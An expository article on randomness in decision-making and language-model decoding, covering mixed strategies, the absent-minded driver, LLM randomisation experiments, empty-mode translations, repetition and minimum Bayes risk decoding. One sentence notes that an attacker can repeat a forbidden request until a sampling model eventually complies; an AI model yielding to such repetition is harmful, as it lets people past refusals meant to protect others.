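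Another test, from complexity theory, is whether a computer with access to random numbers can solve problems that a deterministic one can't solve with similar resources. Icard reported in 2019 that most researchers expected it couldn't, whether the resource was time or memory. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release of mathematical results included a proof for memory. The proof fully derandomises logarithmic-space computation, in which working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. OpenAI then released a Lean proof of the result, according to *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The result supports Yudkowsky's general suspicion of noise, although the deterministic algorithm may need several times as much memory as the randomised one.

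Icard's position falls between the two sides. He thinks there are two good reasons to randomise. The first is that an agent may have run out of time to think, and the best option it has found so far may involve a random choice. A footballer about to take a penalty can't fully predict the goalkeeper, but can pick a side at random to ensure an even chance of shooting the opposite way from the goalkeeper's dive. Further thought might turn up something better, but that doesn't make the random choice a mistake now. A related argument applies when the agent's estimates of utility are unreliable. The second reason is limited memory, which can make randomising better even for an agent with unlimited time to plan.

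### An opponent who predicts the choice

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Suppose the second player can predict how the first one chooses. If the first player always shows heads, the second always shows tails and wins.

Now let the first player show heads with probability $q$ and keep each draw secret. The first player's expected winnings are $2q - 1$ if the opponent shows heads and $1 - 2q$ if the opponent shows tails. The opponent will pick whichever is lower, so the first player can count on only

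$$\min(2q - 1,\; 1 - 2q)$$

This has a maximum of zero at $q = 1/2$, so randomising this way earns a dollar a round more than any fixed choice. The no-gain proof doesn't apply here because the state of the world is the opponent's move, which depends on how the first player chooses.

Game theorists call such a random plan a *mixed strategy*. A *minimax* rule picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. In matching pennies, this rule gives the same answer as the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

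The benefit of randomising is purely defensive. As Yudkowsky points out, someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random will win only a third of the rounds, even against a weak player. Icard adds that a player who knows something about the opponent should use it. If the opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock than paper or scissors, always playing paper beats any random mixture. Randomising also makes sense against opponents who aren't superhuman mind-readers. Steinhardt notes that anyone who keeps losing to a better player can stop the losses this way.

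A widely deployed model does face such opponents. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) describes a tax authority that audits at random so that evaders can't tell who will be checked, and shops that vary their sales so that rivals can't predict their prices. If a company hands decisions like these to a language model, a rival can study the same model in advance as often as it likes.

But the right odds depend on the game's payoffs, and there is no reason for them to match the probabilities in the model's target distribution. Randomising can also help the opponent. If an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until the model complies, a 1% chance of compliance on each try becomes a 63% chance over a hundred tries. And most requests, like the one about the burn, involve no opponent.

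### Limited memory

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced a problem in which randomising helps even though nobody is predicting the choice. A driver is heading home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and at either one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

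A fixed plan has to give the same instruction at both exits. "Exit" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1, so the best fixed plan earns 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability $c$ at each exit, using a fresh random draw each time. The driver gets home with probability $c(1-c)$ and reaches the motel with probability $c^2$. The expected payoff is

$$4c(1-c) + c^2 = 4c - 3c^2$$

Setting the derivative $4 - 6c$ to zero gives $c = 2/3$. The driver should therefore exit with probability 1/3, which earns 4/3.

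The best plan would be to continue once and then exit, which earns 4, but the driver can't carry it out without remembering the first exit. If the driver makes a fresh random draw at each exit, the two draws will sometimes produce that sequence by luck. A single coin toss at the start of the trip would not help, because it would only choose between the two fixed plans, and the no-gain proof covers that choice. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that ordinary forgetting is not enough. Fresh draws can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same decision twice without telling the two occasions apart.

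They called the example a paradox for a different reason. A driver who plans to exit with probability 1/3 will, on reaching an exit, think it 60% likely to be the first one. If the driver recalculates with that belief, assuming the new exit probability would also apply at any later exit, the driver will now prefer to exit with probability 2/3. The driver therefore seems to have reason to abandon the plan, though nothing unexpected has happened. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny any inconsistency, arguing that the driver at an exit controls only the action there and has to treat the action at the other exit as given.

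*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) surveys the replies. Most of the frameworks it covers recover the exit probability of 1/3, but one gives 5/9, which would earn about 1.19 by the payoff formula above. Both answers beat the best fixed plan, so the case for randomising doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

Icard shows that forgetting can matter in more ordinary tasks. An agent must work out whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, but it can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic method starts by guessing 99% and switches permanently to 90% at the first tails. After 100 tosses it is right about 68% of the time, but tails eventually comes up with either coin, so by 500 tosses it does hardly better than chance. A randomised method also switches to 90% at tails, but after each later heads it has a 3% chance of switching back.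 It is right about 77% of the time, however long the tosses go on.

In another of his examples, a driver will pass 35 empty stop signs. Each sign has a 10% chance of a hidden patrol officer, and a ticket for not stopping costs 20 units. Brake wear compounds, so stopping $K$ times costs $1.1^K$. A driver who can keep track of the signs should stop at 32 and skip 3, for an expected cost of about 27.1. For a driver who can't remember earlier signs, always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping costs far more on average. That driver can lower the expected cost to 27.4 by skipping each sign with probability 0.1.

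A deployed model can be in this second driver's position. It can usually read what it has already written within a conversation, but it normally answers each new user without knowing what it told the others. If how good an answer is depends on how many people get it, as when a model recommends the same quiet beach to everyone, randomizing can roughly limit how many people get each answer, even though the model can't track that number from within a single conversation. An operator who keeps a central count can do better. OpenAI's proof about logarithmic memory doesn't remove the advantage of randomizing, because it allows the deterministic algorithm somewhat more memory, while Icard compares agents with exactly the same amount of memory.

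### Identical copies that must act differently

Two copies of a program, in separate rooms, must each output a 0 or a 1. They win if their outputs differ. If the program is deterministic and both copies get the same input, they give the same output and lose. If each copy outputs 1 with probability $q$, using its own random source, they win with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most one half.

A random source is just another input. It helps the copies by making their inputs differ, and other ways of making them differ can work better. If one copy has the label "first" and the other "second", and each outputs its own label, they win every time. The forgetful driver could benefit in the same way. In one reply to the paradox, the economist Itzhak Gilboa treats the driver as two agents, either of whom may come to an exit first. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, this version has an equilibrium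 in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, compared with 4/3 for the best random plan.

Deployed models are in this situation whenever several instances work on a problem from the same prompt. Suppose ten instances each choose one of ten equally promising leads. If they all choose the same favourite, they cover one lead. If each chooses independently at random, with equal probability for every lead, they cover about 6.5 on average. If the instances are numbered and each is assigned a different lead, they cover all ten. Randomness is therefore useful here mainly when nobody can coordinate the instances, as when unrelated customers use the same model without knowing about each other.

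### A value placed on the whole pattern

The no-gain proof also fails if the loss depends on the whole distribution of outputs, as it does with the KL penalty. A mixture can then beat every pure choice in it, because the designer has defined success as producing a certain mixture.

Suppose a thousand people ask about the same unsettled fact, and answer A has a 60% chance of being right while answer B has a 40% chance. If the model always says A, there is a 60% chance that all thousand replies are right and a 40% chance that all are wrong. If it samples A and B in those proportions, about 600 replies will be right if A is true and about 400 if B is true. Sampling lowers the expected number of correct replies from 600 to 520, but it practically eliminates the chance that everyone gets a wrong answer. A designer who fears a shared failure much more than scattered errors could reasonably accept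 this trade.

Here too, a fixed assignment would work at least as well. The operator could use account numbers to send A to exactly 600 users and B to the other 400. Stating the probabilities in the reply, as Wagner and Abend recommend, would avoid the choice.

This exception applies to deployed models more widely than the others do, because deployed models produce many outputs. It justifies sampling in a given task only if someone has a good reason to value the pattern and the target distribution has the right proportions.

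### Exploration is a weaker case

Learning by trial and error seems to require randomness. In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, an agent chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the results so far. A diner who thinks a new restaurant has a 30% chance of being better than the usual one would try the new one with 30% probability, and would revise that figure after each meal.

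On a single visit, Thompson sampling is probability matching, and it does worse than going to the restaurant with the higher expected enjoyment. Its benefit comes later, from what the diner learns, but a deterministic plan can also gather information, such as "Try the new place twice, and return to the old one if both meals disappoint." The no-gain proof applies to whole plans as well as single actions, so for a diner with definite beliefs and a reliable memory, some deterministic plan is at least as good as Thompson sampling. Icard notes that finding the best plan exactly is computationally intractable for problems of this kind. Thompson sampling is a substitute that takes much less computation, so it is an instance of his first reason for randomising.

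The argument is weaker still for a deployed model. An unusual answer improves later ones only if someone records how it turned out and uses the result to change the system. Developers do this in reinforcement learning, where they need varied answers to compare. That is a good reason to sample during training, but it doesn't apply to a finished model whose weights no longer change. Thompson sampling also chooses each option with the probability that it is best, which can be very different from the probability that a model outputs it.

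### Can language models play mixed strategies?

Experiments show that language models are not well suited to games like matching pennies, even though they produce text by random draws. Lingyu Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested whether models recognise when they should randomise, using a game based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji, who won a series of horse races by choosing which of his horses to run against which of his opponent's. In Yang's version the equilibrium is to choose completely at random, and a model could ask the system to make the random choice for it. Weaker models played deterministically whatever the prompt. Stronger models randomised more, especially when the prompt told them that uniform random play was the equilibrium. Against weak opponents, the stronger models sensibly stopped randomising and exploited the opponent's pattern.

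Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested whether models can produce the randomness themselves. They asked for a "1" with a stated probability and a "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times in separate calls. When the stated probability was 49%, all eight models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference.

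The same thing happened in a realistic task. A fragment of genetic sequence matched two genes equally well, and earlier counts implied that the model should assign it to gene A 40% of the time. All five models tested calculated the 40% correctly but then assigned the fragment to gene B in nearly every call.

Foster's experiments, from November 2026, use newer models and separate choosing the right odds from carrying them out. In the game, a version of matching pennies, Row picks Top or Bottom and Column picks Left or Right. Row wants to match Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and gets a larger prize for Top with Left. In equilibrium, Row plays Top exactly half the time however large that prize is, because Row's odds have to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's payoffs haven't changed. Column responds to the larger prize by playing Left less often.

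When the special prize was eight times the base amount, the six models, playing as Row, chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of their replies. They reasoned before choosing and had no random-number tool. People make the same mistake. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human subjects chose Top. In the replies that Foster read, some models calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. One wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

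When the two matching prizes were equal, the models' choices overall resembled equilibrium play, with Top chosen in about half of replies, because the experiment listed Top first in half the prompts. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, so an opponent could have predicted its move perfectly for any one prompt.

In a separate task, Foster told the models which odds to use. After reasoning, they almost always chose the likelier action when the odds were unequal. When shown their earlier choices, they still didn't randomize properly. At even odds, five of the six models switched actions in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, a pattern an opponent can exploit as easily as a constant choice.

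A tool that returns random numbers cut the average gap between the stated and observed frequencies from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. The tool helped less in the game itself, because models could ignore it. With the two larger special prizes, Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of its decisions. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had learnt the models' habits could earn about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Copies of a model are likely to share those habits, so what an opponent learns from one customer's system may work against another's.

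Sampling tokens is therefore a poor substitute for a mixed strategy. It varies the wording of the model's reasoning, but almost every line of reasoning can still end in the same action. When the right odds are known, Foster recommends stating them in the instructions and giving the model a random-number tool.

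## Why can the most probable output be a bad one?

The no-gain proof favours committing to the output with the highest expected utility. The most probable output is guaranteed to be that output only if anything short of an exact match has no value. Machine translation showed how much the two can differ, because translation systems relied for years on beam search, which looks for the most probable translation.

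### Better search, worse translations

A beam search that keeps more partial translations usually finds a more probable result. By 2017 researchers had noticed that this result was often a worse translation, a problem they came to call the *beam search curse*. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows it in an English-German system, using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human one. BLEU peaks when the search keeps ten partial translations, then falls as it keeps more because the translations become too short.

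Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, went further and found the true modes. Their algorithm starts from the beam search result and explores the possible continuations one branch at a time. It abandons a branch as soon as it becomes less probable than the most probable complete translation so far, since each extra token can only lower the branch's probability further. The search is too slow for practical use, but it is guaranteed to find the mode.

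Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a neural model to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German. Beam search scored 30.3 BLEU, although it missed the mode, the model's most probable translation, for 57.7% of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the mode, scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was the empty string, just the end marker. Almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens had an empty mode. A larger and more carefully tuned model did better, but 25.8% of its modes were still empty.

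Forbidding the empty string helped only a little. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. Dividing the log-probability by the length produced translations of about the right length, but exact search then scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for plain beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models have a built-in bias towards short outputs, and that translation systems depend on beam search making the right number of errors. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) draws on psycholinguistics to explain why narrow beams produce such good text.

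### How an unlikely output becomes the mode

An output can be more probable than any other and still almost never occur. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis, illustrates this with 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row:

$$0.6^{100} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{-23}$$

Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable:

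$$0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-30}$$

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads. But about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together they have a probability of about 8%. The chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads is about 97%. In practice, nobody who tosses the coin 100 times will ever see the all-heads sequence.

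Information theory describes this with the *typical set*. The surprise of an outcome $x$ is $-\log_2 P(x)$, measured in bits, and the entropy $H$ is the average surprise. The typical set contains the outcomes whose surprise is close to average:

$$\left| -\log_2 P(x) - H \right| < \epsilon$$

For the coin, $H$ is about 97 bits. A sequence with 60 heads also has a surprise of 97 bits, while 100 heads in a row has only 74. A random draw from a distribution over long sequences is nearly always typical, but the most probable sequence usually isn't.

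An output can be untypical without being bad. In another of Yoshida's examples, each sentence of a text has a small chance of containing a typing error. A typical long text then has several errors, but the most probable text has none. The most probable output is bad when the probability of good outputs is split among so many versions that each is less probable than some bad output that comes in only one version.

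Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out how little bad data this takes. Suppose a task has $N$ equally likely good outputs, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of $K$ equally likely bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/K$. A bad output is therefore the mode whenever

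$$\varepsilon > \frac{K}{N+K}$$

If a short sentence has 20 valid translations and 10 possible bad ones, the most probable output is a valid translation until a third of the data is bad. For a scientific abstract that someone could write in $2^{100}$ ways, the most probable output is bad once the fraction of bad data, $\varepsilon$, exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. Just above that threshold, a user who sampled from the model would almost never see a bad abstract, but a perfect search for the most probable output would return one every time.

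The same thing can happen with the burn question. If the advice had 1,000 equally likely wordings instead of four, a refusal with a total probability of 0.1% would be the most probable output. Yoshida raises this possibility for chatbots, whose refusals use a few stock phrases. A refusal could be the most probable string even when the model has only a 1% chance of refusing.

Real training data does contain empty translations. Yoshida examined a widely used collection of European Parliament proceedings that pairs German texts with their English translations. In about 0.39% of its 1.9 million pairs, or about 1 in 256, the German side has text but the English side is empty. An empty translation can therefore be the most probable output when a sentence leaves the translator more than eight yes-or-no choices of wording, because those choices spread the remaining probability over more than 256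 translations.

### A thousand draws from each sentence

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for the empty translations. Eikema and Aziz argued that the most probable translation was a poor summary of what the model had learnt, and tested this by examining random samples from it. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. The German systems had 5.9 million training sentence pairs, while very little data exists for the other two languages. They tested the systems on sentences held out from the training data and on separate test sets, which for Sinhala and Nepali came from a different domain.

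The random draws resembled human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search outputs differed more and were usually too short. Empty translations were rare among the draws. Depending on the language direction, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences in the separate test sets had at least one empty translation in 1,000 draws, and those sentences averaged about 1.2 each.

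The models also spread their probability over many translations. On held-out sentences, the distinct translations among 1,000 draws covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language direction. On the separate test sets, they covered 6.9% to 9.1% for German and under 1% for Sinhala and Nepali. For 87.3% of the Sinhala-to-English test sentences, all 1,000 draws were different. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary.

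They then used METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, to score the outputs of beam search, a single random draw, and an MBR rule that picked whichever of 30 draws was most similar, on average, to the whole batch. The last column of the table gives the score of the best of the 30 draws, chosen using the human translation.

| Separate test sets | Beam search | One draw | MBR | Best of 30 draws |
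|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Sinhala and Nepali | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |
| All | 28.6 | 22.4 | 28.8 | 32.0 |

A single sample scored worse than beam search overall, by up to 14.4 points for English to German. Eikema and Aziz expected this, because they don't consider plain sampling a decision rule. Their results show that the distribution contains good translations, but not that a system should output a random sample from it.

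The case for MBR was also modest at this stage. Its 0.2-point overall lead came entirely from Sinhala and Nepali, and beam search was 2.7 points better for German. MBR also had an advantage because METEOR was both its utility function and the evaluation metric. Beam search scored higher still, 29.7 overall, on models trained with label smoothing, a common technique that mixes a little uniform noise into the training targets.

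### Can a bad mode be rescued?

Yoshida agrees with Eikema and Aziz that the mode is a poor measure of how well a model has learnt, but doubts that the mode is bad because its probability is low. In one example from Yoshida's thesis, a model translates a Chinese headline about bomb blasts at Thai tourist spots. The mode is the empty string, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," is good even though its probability is lower, at about 1 in 15,000.

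The thesis therefore proposes looking for the most probable output that has some desired property. If $A(y)$ is a property of the output, such as its length, the rule becomes

$$y_{\text{cond}} = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x, A(y) = a)$$

Yoshida used exact search to find the most probable outputs of given lengths, up to 12 tokens. For ten randomly selected long sentences whose most probable translation was empty, the most probable 12-token translation was grammatical in eight cases. With a small model that writes the last sentence of a five-sentence story, 30 randomly selected endings found by the search were all grammatical and fitted the story. Excluding the empty string did not simply expose another bad output, such as one word repeated 12 times.

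The evidence is mixed on whether empty modes come from errors in the model. Yoshida found that longer source sentences had empty modes more often, even though the model gave the empty string a slightly lower probability for them. We would expect this if longer sentences have more good translations to share the probability. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) adds support by studying models that inflect words, a task that leaves little freedom. The empty string was almost never the mode, and greedy search often found the true mode. But the story model had an empty mode for 28.7% of its prompts, although its training stories were clean. Yoshida accepts that this is an error in the model, probably left over from its earlier training. So Stahlberg and Byrne were partly right, but a better model would not always have a better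 mode.

The larger models in the thesis had more varied problems. LLaMA-7B, an open model trained only to continue text, gave its highest probability to an empty output for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it that developers had trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The empty outputs mostly came from open-ended requests. Alpaca's most probable output was empty when the prompt asked for a short paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, but when the prompt asked for the Declaration of Independence, it was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. Even with empty answers forbidden, LLaMA-7B's most probable answer was a stray piece of typesetting code for 17.2% of prompts.

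No list of forbidden strings would catch every such case, so Yoshida used an approximate method called conditional beam search. A separate classifier estimates the probability that a partial answer will have a desired property once finished, such as being complete and relevant. The search adds the logarithm of this estimate to the partial answer's usual score. Classifiers trained on just 500 labelled examples improved LLaMA-7B's answers, and Yoshida and colleagues report that human raters judged the method's outputs better than those of ordinary beam search. Mode-seeking works here only because the classifier adds a separate judgement of what makes an answer good, as a utility function does in the MBR rule.

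### Repetition in longer text

Repetition is another common failure in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured it in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They used each decoding method to continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens, and counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. 73.66% of the greedy outputs were repetitive, compared with 28.94% for beam search and 0.28% for human text.

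Each time a phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, so once a loop starts, a rule that always takes the most likely token can't get out of it. Holtzman and colleagues also compared human and greedy text by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, and greedy text had 1.50. People regularly choose words to which the model gives a low probability, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious.

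Yoshida points out that greedy decoding and beam search can get stuck in a loop that may not be the mode of the whole distribution. As the repetition continues, the end marker becomes less likely, so a complete text made of one repeated phrase can have a very low probability. An exact search for the mode would often return an empty text instead. Consistent with this, GPT-2 beam searches that kept 64 or more candidates tended to stop immediately after the prompt.

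Only 0.22% of the texts produced by plain sampling were repetitive, but their perplexity was 22.73, well above that of human text, and they were often incoherent. Asked to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the model wrote about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence to the thousands of improbable tokens that together get too much probability.

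"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" introduced top-p sampling as a remedy, under the name nucleus sampling. With $p = 0.95$, the generated texts had a perplexity of 13.13, and 0.36% of them were repetitive. The method also scored highest on a combined measure of how hard the output is to tell apart from human writing, at 0.97 compared with 0.67 for plain sampling.

Yoshida and colleagues explain why sampling and mode-seeking fail on different kinds of bad data. Suppose a model has learnt perfectly from 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelt. A sampled story contains ten misspellings on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 contains none. The mode, the single most probable story, contains none because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any error. Frequent, varied errors like these are a problem for sampling. Mode-seeking has trouble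 with bad outputs that are rare but always take the same form.

### Greedy decoding in chat models

Much of this evidence comes from translation systems and models that only continue text. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with sampling in chat models from 2024. They sampled at temperature 1.0 with no cutoff and averaged the scores of 16 to 128 answers per question. The table shows their results for the strongest model they tested and a small open one.

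| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo, greedy | GPT-4-Turbo, sampling | Llama-3-8B, greedy | Llama-3-8B, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 | 84.1 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 | 82.4 | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Arena-Hard (mostly technical requests) | 80.1 | 75.2 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.6 | 50.1 | 26.8 | 29.2 |

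Greedy decoding did better on most tasks, and its largest leads were in programming. Sampling did better for most models on AlpacaEval, which has simpler requests, many of them for information. This fits the earlier point about probability matching, since answers to programming and mathematics problems are either right or wrong.

Song and colleagues illustrate the advantage of greedy decoding with a problem about a boy who has paid \$60 for ten karate classes. His parents won't sign him up again if the classes he attends cost more than \$10 each, so he must attend at least six and can miss four. The small model Qwen2-7B answered "4" under greedy decoding, while 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. But the greedy solution reached 4 by subtracting the \$6 price of a class from the ten classes, which makes no sense. Greedy decoding got the right answer here by luck rather than better reasoning,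 and it would repeat the same mistake every time.

These results don't show that the modes of chat models are good, because greedy decoding doesn't reliably find the mode. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that random sampling can produce more probable sequences than greedy decoding does. The gap between greedy decoding and sampling also depends on the model and the setting. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's differences in the table are small, and sampling from a weak model without a cutoff lets in the same improbable tokens that made GPT-2 incoherent. *EVALOOOP* (2025), which counts how many rounds of a repeated programming test a model can get through, found that 13 models averaged 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

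The most probable outputs of chat models may also be better than those of older systems, because reward training concentrates probability on fewer answers. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet about language processing 20 times, and 18 of the replies began with "Upon". If a model writes nearly the same sonnet each time, the probability of a good answer is split among fewer versions, and a rare bad string is less likely to be the most probable output. Yoshida suggests that beam search might work well on such models for this reason, but expects the problem to return if developers make their models' outputs more varied.

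Developers of current reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, have nevertheless settled on sampling, mostly at a temperature of 1.0. That setting produces less varied output in these models than it did in GPT-2, because reward training has already narrowed the distribution.

Greedy decoding also has more chances to go wrong in long reasoning, because it can fall into a loop at any point over thousands of tokens and because the probability of a correct answer may be split among many derivations. Suppose the greedy derivation has a probability of 3% and ends in a wrong answer, while 100 other derivations, with a probability of 0.8% each, all reach the right one. Greedy decoding would then always be wrong, while a single random draw would be right at least 80% of the time. Drawing several derivations and returning the most common answer would be right even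 more often.

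## How does minimising expected loss work, and when does it win?

Returning the most common answer works only when some of the draws match. The minimum Bayes risk (MBR) rule can also work for outputs that rarely match exactly, such as letters and translations, because its utility function can give partial credit for similarity.

### The procedure

The system first draws $S$ outputs, $y_1, \dots, y_S$, from the model. Each one is a candidate, and the other $S-1$ draws stand in for the unknown right answer. The utility function scores the candidate against each stand-in, and the system returns the candidate with the highest average:

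$$y_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{S-1} \sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Suppose the burn question produces five draws:

- A: "Cool it under running water for 20 minutes."
- B: "Cool it under running water for 20 minutes, then cover it with cling film."
- C: "Cover it with cling film."
- D and E: "Sorry, I can't give medical advice."

The table uses invented similarity scores, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical.

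| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Against E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.25 |

The system returns B because A and C both resemble it, although they hardly resemble each other. An exact-match utility would have chosen the refusal, the only string that came up twice.

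The procedure needs $S$ sampled outputs and $S(S-1)$ comparisons, which is 20 comparisons for five outputs, 870 for 30 and 65,280 for 256. In *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, Jinnai (2025) says total computation grows with $GS + US^2$, where $G$ is the computation needed to generate one output and $U$ the computation needed for one comparison. The theoretical bound on the chosen output's shortfall in quality shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, so halving it takes four times as many outputs and about 16 times as many comparisons.

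Several methods reduce the computation. The system can start with a few draws, keep doubling the number, and stop when the same output wins twice in a row. It can also compare each candidate with only some of the draws. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) chose among 256 translations using COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. The winners averaged 83.1 on COMET when candidates were compared with either 256 draws or 32, and 82.3 with four. Faster algorithms reduce the number of comparisons to the order of $S \log S$. Developers can also train the model to produce the winning outputs directly, which moves the computation from use to training.

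### Voting on final answers

The majority vote described earlier, known as *self-consistency*, is this procedure with a utility function that checks only whether two final answers match. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, voting over 40 draws raised PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

The right answer only needs to be the most common answer among the draws, even if it falls short of a majority. If it comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong answers come up 10% of the time each, a large enough vote will almost always pick it. The vote fails if a single wrong answer comes up 35% of the time.

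Self-consistency samples several answers from the model internally, then commits to the most common one. Suppose the model reaches answer A in 60% of its draws and B in 40%. If the system prints a single draw, 40% of users get B. If it takes a majority vote, that falls to about 10% with 41 draws and about 2% with 101. Sampling identifies the model's most frequent answer, and very little of the randomness reaches the user. The extra draws make the system more likely to answer A, but they add no evidence about whether A is true.

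### Using a judge as the utility function

Most requests to a chat model have no short final answer to compare. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) instead used a *judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge, Prometheus-2-7B, graded each of 30 draws from 1 to 5, using each of the other draws in turn as the reference answer. They compared this with *best-of-N*, in which the same judge grades each draw on its own and the system returns the highest-graded draw.

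The experiments covered five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the answers on two benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score is the percentage of comparisons won against answers from GPT-4. The score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, is a grade out of 10. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points) | MT-Bench (points) |
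|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| MBR, similarity of text embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| MBR, word overlap (ROUGE) | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR, learned similarity (BERTScore) | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| Best-of-N, judge | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR, judge | +3.6 | +0.28 |

With MBR, Llama-2-13B scored 23.4% on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the 22.8% that Llama-2-70B scored with greedy decoding. The gains levelled off at about 20 draws. They were largest for writing and recommendations and smaller for mathematics and programming.

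Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the judge does better with MBR than with best-of-N. Judges are more accurate when they have an answer to compare against, even an imperfect one, and averaging many grades reduces the effect of any single mistake. Both explanations fit the results with a different judge, Llama-3-70B, which improved MT-Bench scores by 0.41 with MBR but only 0.06 with best-of-N.

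They then trained two small models to prefer the draws that ranked first under MBR to those that ranked last. After three rounds, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.3% on AlpacaEval with greedy decoding. Before training, it had scored 8.2% with greedy decoding and 13.6% with MBR. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 5.2% to 8.9%, just below the 10.0% it had reached with MBR. This training makes MBR's choices part of the model's own distribution, so even a plain random draw should reflect them.

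### Fitting the loss to the kind of answer

The best output under MBR depends heavily on the loss, and for simple kinds of answer a short formula gives it.

| Kind of answer | Loss | Output with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 for any mismatch | The most common label |
| A set of items | 1 for each item wrongly added or left out | Every item that appears in at least half of the draws |
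| A number | Squared error | The mean |
| A number | Absolute error | The median |
| A probability forecast | KL divergence | The average of the forecasts |

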